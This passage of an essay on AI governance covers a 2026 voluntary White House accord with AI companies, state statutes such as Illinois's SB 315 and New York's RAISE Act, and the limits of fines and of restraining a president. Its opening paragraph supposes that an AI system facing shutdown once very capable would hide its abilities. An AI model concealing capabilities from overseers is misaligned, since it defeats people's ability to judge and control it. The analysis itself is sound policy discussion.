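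Waiting for a clear sign of danger is risky too. If people plan to stop an AI system once it becomes very capable, the system has reason to hide its abilities. An owner who expects regulators to act at that point has the same reason. Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI still depends on people, as well as what it can do. An owner could also try to hide how much his AI depends on people, but outsiders can count his employees and suppliers more easily than they can test a secret model.

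### A voluntary accord and a statute

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps..." (September 2026).

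The companies made this commitment while they still needed employees, customers and the goodwill of officials, so the timing was good. But the accord did little to preserve anyone's ability to penalize a company for breaking it later. An auditor may discover that a company has broken the commitment, and the news might drive away staff or customers. But a company that no longer needed them could ignore the auditor or stop hiring one.

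A statute with an outside enforcer, such as Illinois's SB 315, binds a company's owner until legislators repeal it or a court sets it aside, whereas he can leave a voluntary accord if he changes his mind. State officials do not work for the president, so an owner cannot escape state law merely by being on good terms with the White House. Congress could still override the states, as several AI companies have asked it to.

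A fine may not be much of a threat. New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $3 million, and a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than 80 minutes. A court order to stop using a system could cost the company far more, if officials could still enforce it against a company run largely by AI.

Neither kind of agreement does much to restrain a head of government. The White House accord covers what companies do, and the president said he would choose the person to oversee it. A state can take a company to court, but under the US Constitution it cannot regulate how the federal government uses its own AI. Any legal limits on a president's AI systems would have to come from Congress or the federal courts, and the president's own administration would run the systems.
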